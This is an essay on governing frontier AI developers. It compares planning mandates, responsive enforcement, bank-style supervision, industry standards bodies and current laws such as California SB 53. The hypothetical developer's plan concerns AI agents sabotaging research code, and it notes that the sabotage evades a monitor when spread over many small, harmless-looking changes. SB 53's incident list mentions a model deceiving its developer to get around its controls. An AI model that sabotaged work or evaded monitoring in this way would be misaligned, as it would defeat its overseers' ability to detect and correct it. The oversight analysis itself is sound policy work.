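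Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the person meant to supervise the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. This is speculation, but it shows how a reviewer could notice a missing test before an accident.

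Their article covers AI in general, from film recommendations to delivery robots, and much of its argument depends on this range. They ask companies to manage the risks of systems throughout development and use, but do not call for a multi-year plan or a regulator that forecasts what future models will do.

### The Massachusetts programme

Massachusetts runs a planning regulator under its 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act, according to the state's summary, *About the Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) Program*. Facilities that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must report what they use, write a plan every two years for using less, and pay a fee.

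In its plan, the company has to trace each chemical through the production process. *Developing TUR Plans*, a guide from the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), lists the plan's contents, including each chemical's purpose, quantity and cost, where it ends up, and the options the company considered for reducing it. The company must assess whether each option is technically feasible and what its economic effects would be. It keeps the full plan at the facility and sends the state a summary, but an official can ask to inspect the full plan.

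A state-certified planner must approve each plan. TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Planners* describes two types. General practice planners take a 48-hour course to prepare for a state exam, and can work as consultants for many clients. Limited practice planners can certify plans only for the facility that employs them. Certification lasts two years, and planners must keep up their training. Since a company can use its own employee, the signature is better evidence that the planner is competent than that the planner is independent.

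The state divides the public work among three bodies. The Department of Environmental Protection certifies planners, collects data and takes enforcement action, according to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. The Office of Technical Assistance has no regulatory powers and gives companies free, confidential advice on site. TURI, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, trains planners and sponsors research, according to its *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview*. The companies' fees support all this work.

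Keeping advice separate from enforcement makes it easier for companies to be candid. A manager who admits a weakness to an inspector risks a penalty, but can discuss it with a confidential adviser. Companies would tell an AI regulator less if its staff both advised and punished them.

Companies in Massachusetts do not have to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the state wants companies to find reductions that make economic sense for them, and many have acted on at least part of their plans. But a company that uses less of a chemical may save money on buying it and disposing of the waste, whereas a developer that delays a model to improve its safeguards usually loses revenue. AI regulators could copy the certified planners, the confidential advice and the research institute, but letting developers ignore their plans would be much riskier for safeguards that bring them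 no profit.

### A planning cycle for frontier AI

A regulator for frontier AI could run a similar process. Each January, for example, it could publish a forecast of what AI models may be able to do over the next three years, based on test results that companies share in confidence and on the views of independent forecasters. The forecast might give a 10% chance that a model can do a research team's work without supervision by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. A company could disagree, but it would have to give reasons, so it could not avoid preparing for a danger by quietly assuming that it is far away.

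Each company then lists the risks that these capabilities would create in its own business. A company whose AI agents write much of its training code would list sabotage by those agents. One that lets business partners run copies of its models would worry more about theft.

The company next works out when it must start on each safeguard:

latest start = date needed − time to build − time to test

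Suppose a developer needs an isolated data centre that takes 18 months to build and three months to test. To have it ready by the end of 2027, when the forecast gives a 10% chance of the dangerous capability, the developer should have started by the end of March 2026. If it first works this out in January 2027, it is already nine months late. If it plans instead for the end of 2028, when the chance reaches 50%, it still has three months before it must start. The choice of date determines how much risk the company is taking, and a written plan shows which date it chose while there is still time to object.

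The plan also assigns people, money and computing power to each safeguard. The regulator can then compare the companies' plans. It might find that five companies are relying on a method for detecting sabotage that nobody has invented, and that none has more than three people working on it. No company could discover this alone, because it cannot see its rivals' plans. The regulator could fund a shared project or lend specialists to the companies.

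Forecasts will often be wrong, so each safeguard needs to be tied to a test result as well as a date. If a model reaches that result early, the company must put the agreed safeguard in place then, even if it had planned to do so a year later.

The regulator reads each company's plan and replies in writing. It can question a date or suggest a test that has worked elsewhere, and the company must answer. It does not approve the plan, partly because a regulator that had approved a bad plan would be slow to criticise it later. The following January, the company reports which milestones it met, explains every date it changed and adds another year to the plan.

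### A three-year plan with a late milestone

In a January 2027 filing, a hypothetical developer might say it is mainly worried that its own AI agents will soon do most of its research, and that it might not notice if they sabotaged the work or if a foreign government stole the model.

| Due | Milestone | What the developer will do if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Keep records of everything AI agents do in its code and training systems | Remove the agents from any system without records |
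| December 2027 | Have a monitoring system that catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers plant | Once a model reaches the trigger, have staff approve every change that agents make to training code |
| September 2028 | Move the weights of its best models to an isolated data centre | Keep a temporary limit of 20 staff with access to the weights |
| June 2029 | Have outside experts spend three months trying, and failing, to steal a dummy model | Train no larger model until it passes a repeat test |
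| December 2029 | Show that the monitoring works on models more capable than the monitor | Use only models that the monitor can handle |

The trigger is a model that completes five of ten month-long research projects without help. The data centre will not be ready until nine months after the forecast's cautious date, so the developer will limit access to the weights from December 2027.

In October 2027, the monitoring system catches only 70 of the 100 planted acts. It misses sabotage that agents spread over many small, harmless-looking changes. The developer tells the regulator that it will miss the December date and proposes June 2028. The regulator asks why June is realistic, and the developer replies that it has moved six engineers to the project. The regulator knows from other companies' plans that two rivals are stuck on the same problem. It arranges for the three developers to pool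 their test cases and pays a university team to study them.

A new model completes six of the ten research projects in February 2028. The monitoring is still not good enough, so staff must now approve every change to the training code, which slows the developer's research. In July, the monitoring system reaches the milestone seven months late, catching 96 of the 100 planted acts, and the developer lifts the restriction.

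An auditor applying a standard for existing models in December 2027 might have found nothing wrong, because the model that needed the monitoring did not yet exist. The plan gave the developer and the regulator four months' warning. But the plan worked because the developer honestly reported a poor result and accepted slower research. A less honest developer could have tested the monitor only on easy cases and reported success.

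### How AI companies have begun to plan

A detailed plan may suggest more knowledge than anyone has. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should begin with rough safety practices and keep improving them, much as they do with their products. A nuclear regulator can quantify the risk from a limited set of accidents that might damage a reactor, but nobody can yet do this for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because it would require knowing which steps the model makes easier, for whom and by how much. Good evidence may not be available until a dangerous model exists, and Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management could take decades to develop.

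Karnofsky therefore rejects both stopping AI development until risk management is mature and delaying regulation until then while development continues. He favours if-then commitments like those in companies' safety frameworks, which the companies can revise as they learn. Google DeepMind described its first framework, from early 2024, as exploratory. Karnofsky advises critics to focus less on how rigorous these documents are and more on how often companies revise them and whether they list and eventually settle the open questions.

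His argument supports revising the plan every year better than it supports planning the third year in detail. Revisions also make the regulator's job harder, because it must tell whether a company is correcting its plan or backing away from it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The company said a longer interval would avoid rushed, poorer tests. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to do less testing could have given the same reason.

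Anthropic has since gone further towards dated planning. A new version of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short and introduced two kinds of document. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that models behave as intended) and public policy. Many of the goals compete with commercial priorities and need several departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that publishing them will force it to make room for the work. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, the company accepts that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but they are not hard commitments.

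The first eight months produced mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company was moderately confident in February that by January 2027 it could build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic finished it in October. In 24 comparisons on the biological weapons filters, the automated system beat the best outside entry 23 times and matched it once. It took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programme. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the goal had a date and a test of success, so a regulator could have checked the claim.

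Anthropic also changed other goals. It postponed the first phase of its extreme-security study from May to September 2026 to work on more immediate security improvements. In October it described the project as broadly complete, but acknowledged that it had given little attention to physical security. It retired a goal on alignment 18 days after the target date. It had done much of the work, but had tested its own arguments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing new. Each decision may have been sensible, and the company published its reasons, but nobody outside the company had the authority to question them before it changed the plan.

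The Roadmap also covers a much shorter period than the planning model requires. In October 2026, the latest target date on Anthropic's list was 1 July 2027, less than nine months away.

The second new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, describes the main threats, test results and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also list changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he had been sceptical of these reports but decided after the August edition that he had been wrong. He found a lot of new information in it that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. One reader's opinion is limited evidence, but it suggests that regular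 reporting can give outsiders useful information, not just publicity.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal on an online forum, describes a regulator that would put every company on the same calendar. Before training a more advanced model, a company would register a plan stating how it expected the model to behave and what would make it stop training. On 1 January the regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run. It would treat all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, test them and approve the safe ones on 31 December. A company would gain nothing by finishing early, so it would have less reason to skip safety work. Researchers could then study the approved models for a year. If no model passed, the regulator would have to delay the next increase in size.

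This would solve part of the coordination problem, but the author concedes that it would not address dangers from models trained with far less computing power. A commenter on the post worries that a sudden improvement in algorithms would make a limit on size much less useful. Approval also depends mainly on the regulator's tests, which brings the proposal close to the audit model. The plans cover a single training run, and the regulator does not help companies write them.

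None of these examples includes every part of the planning model. Coglianese and Crum would make planning compulsory, but they do not ask the regulator for forecasts or shared research. Anthropic has set dated goals without a regulator. The forum proposal includes a regulator and a common calendar but no multi-year plans. The Massachusetts programme combines compulsory plans with public help, but the companies it covers mostly have to reduce their use of known chemicals, whereas AI developers would have to prepare for systems that do not yet exist.

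### Whether this is self-regulation

Critics can object that a company is regulating itself if it writes its own plan, chooses its own dates and judges its own progress. This criticism fits Anthropic's current policy well. The chief executive and another senior staff member normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company can change a goal when it likes. The policy requires external review of a Risk Report only in limited cases, such as when the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

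Supporters of the planning model reply that a law can make planning compulsory while leaving the plan's content to the company. It could require the company to file a plan by a fixed date, cover certain risks, have a qualified planner certify the plan, and report every missed milestone and changed date. A regulator can check whether the company meets each of these duties and fine it if it doesn't or if it lies. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* calls a government in this position a "meta-regulator": it directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

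Some laws already work this way. An American meat plant does not need approval for its safety plan, but the plant breaks the law if the plan proves inadequate or if it ships contaminated food, according to Coglianese and Lazer. The Environmental Protection Agency can inspect a chemical plant without warning to check whether it is following its own plan. Under a similar law for AI, Anthropic would have had to explain its retired alignment goal to officials who could see the unpublished evidence, and its competitors would have had to file plans too. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

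A planning law's effectiveness depends on how precisely it describes a good plan. Massachusetts asks for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives to toxic chemicals, which leaves inspectors little to enforce. The Environmental Protection Agency requires written instructions on eight topics, including how to start a chemical process and how to shut it down in an emergency. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague requirements make it easier for companies to capture inspectors, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility that made planning attractive. As a middle course, an AI law could let companies choose their safeguards but require a date, a responsible executive, a test of success and a fallback for each one.

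These requirements would not turn an unambitious plan into an ambitious one. The regulator could compare companies and question the one that had promised least, but this would not help if all of them had promised little. The regulator would also need staff who could recognise a weak plan. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report which found that American meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the safety plans they reviewed.

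Fining companies for every missed date would encourage them to choose easy targets. A better rule might punish a company for not following its fallback plan. Research can take longer than expected even when a company acts in good faith, as it did for the developer with the faulty monitoring system, but a company can always have its staff check the code until the monitoring works.

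## Designs that combine planning, supervision and penalties

Fining a company for ignoring a fallback plan that it wrote itself combines both models. Many scholars of regulation reject the choice between helping companies and punishing them, and think good oversight usually does both.

The case for combining these approaches starts with the differences between companies. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always disobey, and the other 75% would probably obey only if they believed the government would punish the 5%. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are roughly right, most companies will stop complying with a regulator that only advises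 once they see rule-breakers prosper. Relying only on punishment would waste effort on companies that would have cooperated, and teach them to hide their problems.

### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a regulator start with persuasion, move to heavier sanctions if a company does not cooperate, and ease off when it does. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid, with the mild ones at the base because the regulator uses them most, and the harshest at the top. A later article, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, describes this as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

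If an AI developer misses a deadline in its safety plan and ignores its own fallback, the regulator might first ask for an explanation, then send a written warning, publish the failure, fine the developer, restrict its internal use of the model and finally ban it from training new ones. The middle steps make the threat believable, because a developer knows that no regulator would close it down over one late milestone. A regulator that could only do that would have little power over smaller failures. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls the ideal regulator a "Benign Big Gun", which can speak softly because it has severe sanctions and many lesser ones.

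Ayres and Braithwaite add another pyramid for the form of regulation. A company that behaves well may regulate itself. If self-regulation fails, the government can require the company to write its own rules and submit them for approval. The government then enforces those rules when the company does not, which Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation. If that also fails, the government can write the rules itself. An AI company could work under the planning model while it cooperates and face strict audits against government standards if it stops cooperating. The threat of those audits would give the company a reason to take its own plan seriously.

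### The game between company and regulator

Scholz explains why this mixture can work even without goodwill on either side. In his air pollution example, a company can comply voluntarily or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule strictly. The table gives the company's yearly cost and the pollution removed.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
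| Company complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

Scholz based two of the outcomes on real cases in California and estimated the figures himself. The law required companies to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. In one district, a company instead changed its production process with the regulator's tacit consent, which cut pollution more and cost less than a scrubber would have. In another district, a company fought the regulator for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. The other two outcomes are hypothetical. A company might mislead a flexible regulator about how much pollution it had cut, or a regulator might demand the scrubber even after a company had paid for its own improvements.

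If the two sides meet only once, the company evades, because that saves it $1 million whatever the regulator does. The regulator enforces strictly, because that removes another 25 tons whatever the company does. This outcome costs the company $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both sides would prefer a cost of $2 million and 100 tons removed. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if they meet every year. Suppose the regulator follows a rule called tit for tat. It starts out flexible, and after that it is strict with any company that evaded the year before and flexible with the rest. Let w be the value today of a dollar next year, allowing for the cost of capital and the chance that the relationship ends. In millions of dollars, a company that always complies pays

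2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − w)

and a company that always evades pays

1 + 3w + 3w² + … = 1 + 3w ÷ (1 − w)

Scholz puts w at 0.8 for an average industrial company. At that value, complying costs $10 million in total, switching between complying and evading every year costs about $11.7 million, and evading costs $13 million, so complying is cheapest. If w is below 0.5, the company gives the future too little weight, and evading is cheaper.

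The regulator has to forgive as well as punish. A company that stops evading pays $4 million in its first year of compliance, while the regulator is still strict, and $2 million a year after that. With w at 0.8, reform costs $12 million in total, compared with $15 million for continued evasion. But if the regulator kept a permanent blacklist, compliance would cost the company $4 million every year and evasion only $3 million, so it would never reform.

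Cooperation also depends on how quickly the regulator notices evasion. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer gap between rounds. If the regulator takes two years to discover what a company did, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it takes four years, w falls to 0.41 and evasion becomes the company's better strategy. In the early 1980s figures he cites, the American workplace-safety agency had 1,515 sites for each inspector, while California's milk and dairy inspectors, who had a more cooperative reputation, had 63. A regulator of a dozen AI companies could watch them much more closely than either agency watched its sites.

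AI developers may care less about future dealings with a regulator than industrial companies do. Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance that within a year it will be bankrupt, or so far ahead that no regulator can restrain it. Then w, the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, drops from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and evasion becomes the better strategy. If the regulator noticed and responded within six months, w for each round would rise to about 0.69, which could restore cooperation.

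Regulators can also be tempted to punish firms that cooperate. Scholz observes that after a well-publicised disaster, an agency under public pressure is likely to crack down on every firm, including those that cooperated. An AI regulator that fined a company for a weakness it had disclosed in its plan might win one easy case, but companies would probably disclose much less in later plans.

The game is of little use for studying problems that neither the regulator nor the developer understands. Its players eventually learn what the other side did and what that achieved, but a developer could follow its plan faithfully and still not know whether a safeguard would work against a more capable model.

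### Continuous supervision

An annual audit may be too slow to sustain this kind of cooperation. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues instead for the kind of supervision banks have long had, in which officials have broad rights to information and discretion over how to act on it.

The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's work, safeguards and test results. They could ask for more information, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

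Discretion makes supervision flexible but also controversial, because supervisors may treat similar companies differently and a company cannot always tell in advance what will satisfy them. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore accepts supervision only where it could achieve a goal that no other approach can, and where that goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions because fixed rules would quickly become outdated, and because many of the worst risks are still speculative and supervisors could watch for them without restricting developers too early.

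A later essay on the forum LessWrong, by Bennett, describes the standing teams that would do this work. In 2014, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important bank groups. A team like this gets to know a company's technology, habits and key people. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants they oversee, but Bennett expects AI supervisors to work mostly from elsewhere. They would visit to study a model's inner workings, so the company would not have to send them a copy of the model.

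Bennett describes several layers of monitoring. Software could continuously check data from the company's own monitoring systems, while staff read frequent reports and met managers, asking, for example, how they had become comfortable with a decision. Occasionally the team would study one subject in depth, perhaps by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test. The team would usually start with the company's risk management process and look into particular risks if that process seemed weak. The monitoring would cover the months between releases, including any internal use of a new model.

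A determined company could still keep secrets. Finance workers are not allowed to discuss business on private messaging accounts, because supervisors need to be able to read the messages, but the workers can always talk in person. Supervisors also depend on the company to select and summarise information, since a team of 20 cannot read everything that thousands of employees produce.

Bennett thinks supervision worsens regulatory capture more than other forms of regulation do. Supervisors may hope for a better-paid job at the company, or come to share its outlook after years of daily contact. Outsiders have little chance to notice because much of the supervisors' work is confidential. Wills's remedies, which Bennett repeats, include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, barring them for several years from working for a company they supervised, and appointing a devil's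 advocate. Regulators could also examine the same subject at every company at once, which might expose a team that had become lenient. However, each supervisor who moves takes away some of the knowledge that justified having a standing team.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a private arrangement with some of the same features. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators inside a company could notice problems between releases, as supervisors would. But a voluntary commitment gives them no legal right to information and no power to delay a release, and it doesn't legally require anyone to act on what they find.

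### Plans that a regulator can reject

Regulators have more influence over a company's plan if they must accept the plan before the company can do something it wants. Large American banks and the operators of British offshore oil platforms have both worked under such rules.

From 2011, the Federal Reserve required each large bank to submit a capital plan every year. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The plan covered the next nine quarters, estimated the bank's losses in a severe recession and set out what the bank intended to pay its shareholders. The Federal Reserve also simulated such a recession in its own stress test to check whether the bank would still have enough capital after those payments.

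The Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan on quantitative grounds, if the bank would run short of capital, or on qualitative grounds, if its planning or risk management was unreliable. In 2014, for example, Citigroup had enough capital, but the Federal Reserve still objected because of weaknesses in how the bank projected revenue and losses in parts of its global business. Citigroup had to give up its planned increase in its dividend and share buybacks, which gave its shareholders an immediate reason to want better planning.

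The Federal Reserve later gave up much of this power. In 2017 it stopped making qualitative objections to large banks with simpler businesses, and in 2019 it exempted most of the others, citing improvements in their planning. In 2020 it replaced the quantitative objection with a formula that uses stress test results to set how much extra capital a bank must hold. A bank that falls short faces automatic limits on its payments to shareholders. Supervisors still examine how banks plan, but mostly as part of their routine work.

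An AI regulator would find this precedent hard to follow. The Federal Reserve could fall back on a numerical test because a bank's capital can be measured. Frontier AI has no comparable measure, so a regulator would have to rely on qualitative judgements, which are harder to defend when a company calls them arbitrary.

In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, the British government required the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the installation is acceptably safe. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show how it controls the risk. It cannot operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case. Independent specialists verify the most safety-critical equipment. Inspectors check whether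 the operator follows its safety case, and they can stop dangerous work and prosecute.

Under the original 1992 rules, operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. Since 2005, they have had to review them thoroughly at least every five years and get the regulator's acceptance again before a major change. Five years may suit a steel platform, because engineers understand its main dangers, such as escaping gas. Several generations of frontier AI models could come and go in that time. The rule on major changes is the better precedent for AI, because a similar rule would require a new safety case for any large jump in capability, whenever it happened.

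### A FINRA for AI

Another group of proposals would give the industry much of the work. In July 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release models in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations).

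Thomas had already proposed a more detailed version. Congress would give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, through which most leading developers already coordinate on managing risk. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and developers would lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules. The body could change a technical test immediately, and the government agency overseeing it would have a limited time to suspend the change. Since every leading developer would have to belong, they could agree on safety standards without breaking competition law. Thomas does not ask for multi-year plans, but the same exemption would allow rivals to agree on a deadline for all of them to have a safeguard ready.

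Nguyen and colleagues worry that if developers fund the body, they may influence how it judges them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings proved unreliable. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that a board's priorities can still drift from the public's.

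An independent body also needs access to the models. Outside evaluators currently get access only with the company's consent, under a confidentiality agreement, and for one release at a time. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could deny that evaluator access to its next model. But access to every developer's unreleased models would make the new body an obvious target for foreign spies.

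Nguyen and colleagues would address these problems by splitting the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Research institutions and non-profit groups with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Each developer would commit its money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in one multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues would also rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than a single model on a single day, which brings their design close to supervision.

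Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, is more concerned about who imposes penalties. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he points out that American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the government had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could ban a developer's model would face the same objection. Requiring government review first would resolve this but slow the body down, and speed is one of the main reasons for making it private.

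Frazier would therefore leave fines, suspensions and bans to the government. Several specialised private bodies, each overseen by an existing agency, would develop and run the tests. The health department, for example, might oversee the body for biological risks. He acknowledges that developers might try to choose the most lenient body, so he proposes common minimum standards.

### Regulatory markets

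Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private companies or non-profits to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, but could choose which one and switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the government's goals to keep their licences. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

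Hadfield and Clark want to attract money and talent into methods of overseeing AI. They doubt that governments can develop the necessary technology themselves, even if they recruit good engineers. In their example for frontier AI, which concerns biological weapons, a government-appointed expert group would license firms that attack models to find ways around their safeguards. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. A licensed firm could then set requirements for the developers that hired it and, with government authorisation, fine them.

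Developers who can choose their private regulator have a reason to pick a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that the system works only if the government checks the private regulators' results and is ready to revoke their licences. Thomas objects that the expert group would then have to run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. Hadfield and Clark reply that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing, say, 1,000 AI companies.

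Their reply is convincing for common uses of AI, such as hiring software, but less so for frontier AI, which has only about a dozen developers. If each private regulator needed at least three clients, twelve developers could support four regulators at most. Losing one client could cost a regulator a third of its income, which would make it reluctant to fail a client. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

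Outcomes are also harder to measure for frontier AI. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by the number of accidents, but a year without a biological attack does not show that the tests were good. So the expert group would have to judge the private regulators' methods, much as an auditor judges a developer's.

### Separating the adviser from the enforcer

The designs give planning, checking and punishing to different people.

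| Design | Who plans or sets the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation | Company writes the rules; government ratifies them | Company, then government | Government, if the company does not enforce its own rules |
| Continuous supervision | Company, with advice from supervisors | A standing government team | The supervisors |
| Embedded evaluators | Company | Outside evaluators | Nobody, unless a law provides for it |
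| Bank capital plans | Bank | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve |
| Offshore safety cases | Operator | Independent specialists and government inspectors | Regulator and courts |
| FINRA-style body, as Thomas proposes | Industry body, subject to government approval | Industry body or outside auditors | Industry body, with the final say for government |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators choose methods | Private regulators, which the government audits | Private regulators; government can revoke their licences |

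Continuous supervision raises the most serious doubt about impartiality, because the officials who advise a company also judge it. A supervisor who has spent months improving a safety plan has a stake in it. If the plan fails, the supervisor must either blame the company for following official advice or admit that the advice was bad. The company can contest a fine by pointing out that a government expert recommended the safeguard. For a similar reason, American law forbids accounting firms to keep the books of listed companies they audit.

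The usual solution is to give the roles to different bodies. Before the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain's energy department both encouraged oil and gas production and oversaw safety on the platforms. Lord Cullen recommended transferring responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, and the government agreed. Massachusetts separates its confidential advisers on toxic chemicals from its inspectors. An Australian proposal for AI would divide the work between a regulator and an institute.

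Separating advice from enforcement has drawbacks. If a developer tells a confidential adviser that its monitoring does not work, the enforcer may not find out for months, and the delay makes evasion more attractive. The law could require the adviser to report any immediate danger. It could also keep only the conversation confidential, so that the enforcer could still demand the underlying test results and punish the developer for hiding them. The two bodies would still compete for the few people who understand frontier models well enough to do either job. They could share a laboratory that runs tests for both but takes no part in advising or punishing.

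A regulator can give some kinds of help without creating the conflict. It can publish a forecast for the whole industry, or pay for research into detecting sabotage, without endorsing any company's plan. It can also question a date in a plan without proposing another. The conflict begins when officials tell one developer which safeguard to build or when to have it ready, so this is the advice that most needs to come from a separate body.

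## What laws and proposals require so far

By December 2026, most legislators who had acted on frontier AI had required developers to publish safety frameworks, and some had added outside checks. None had required a multi-year safety plan, and no public body had a clear duty to help developers prepare for more capable models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, covers developments up to June 2026. It compares six American state bills, the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of international company pledges and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce those risks. They differ on who checks this work and on which companies and harms they cover.

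The table puts laws in force first and voluntary arrangements last.

| Regime | Legal status | Published framework | Outside check | Forward plan | Help from a public body | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, and the company must follow it | Optional | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, under the Code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Forecasts of risk only | Support for drafting the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of a model |
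| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | Optional | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved; audits start in 2028 | Yes | Annual independent audit | No | No | Duties are legally binding |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register by 2029 | Not covered | Optional; the laws regulate the auditors | No | No | An auditor can lose its registration |
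| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in Congress | Yes | Independent audits | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary | Duties would be legally binding |
| Australia's plan | Announced; no draft law | Yes | Independent evaluation | Not announced | Safety Institute would supply expertise | "Significant", amount undecided |
| June 2026 federal order | Voluntary | No | Government tests before release | No | Test results | None |
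| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | External auditor | Roadmap for internal controls | No | None |

### California's binding promises

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Since January 2026, the law has applied to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined as those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

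SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the developer must then follow its framework. If it doesn't, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law therefore turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, much like the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no state official has to approve the framework first.

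The law also requires developers to report to the state between releases. They have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, or a theft of weights that leads to injury. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Large developers must also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover the period before release, when auditors who review only product launches would have nothing to examine.

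The fine for one violation is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a safety commitment can therefore withdraw it first.

It is unclear which companies the law covers. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic among the companies that California and EU rules govern. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so the estimates are probably too low, and a regulator would have to ask the companies to be certain.

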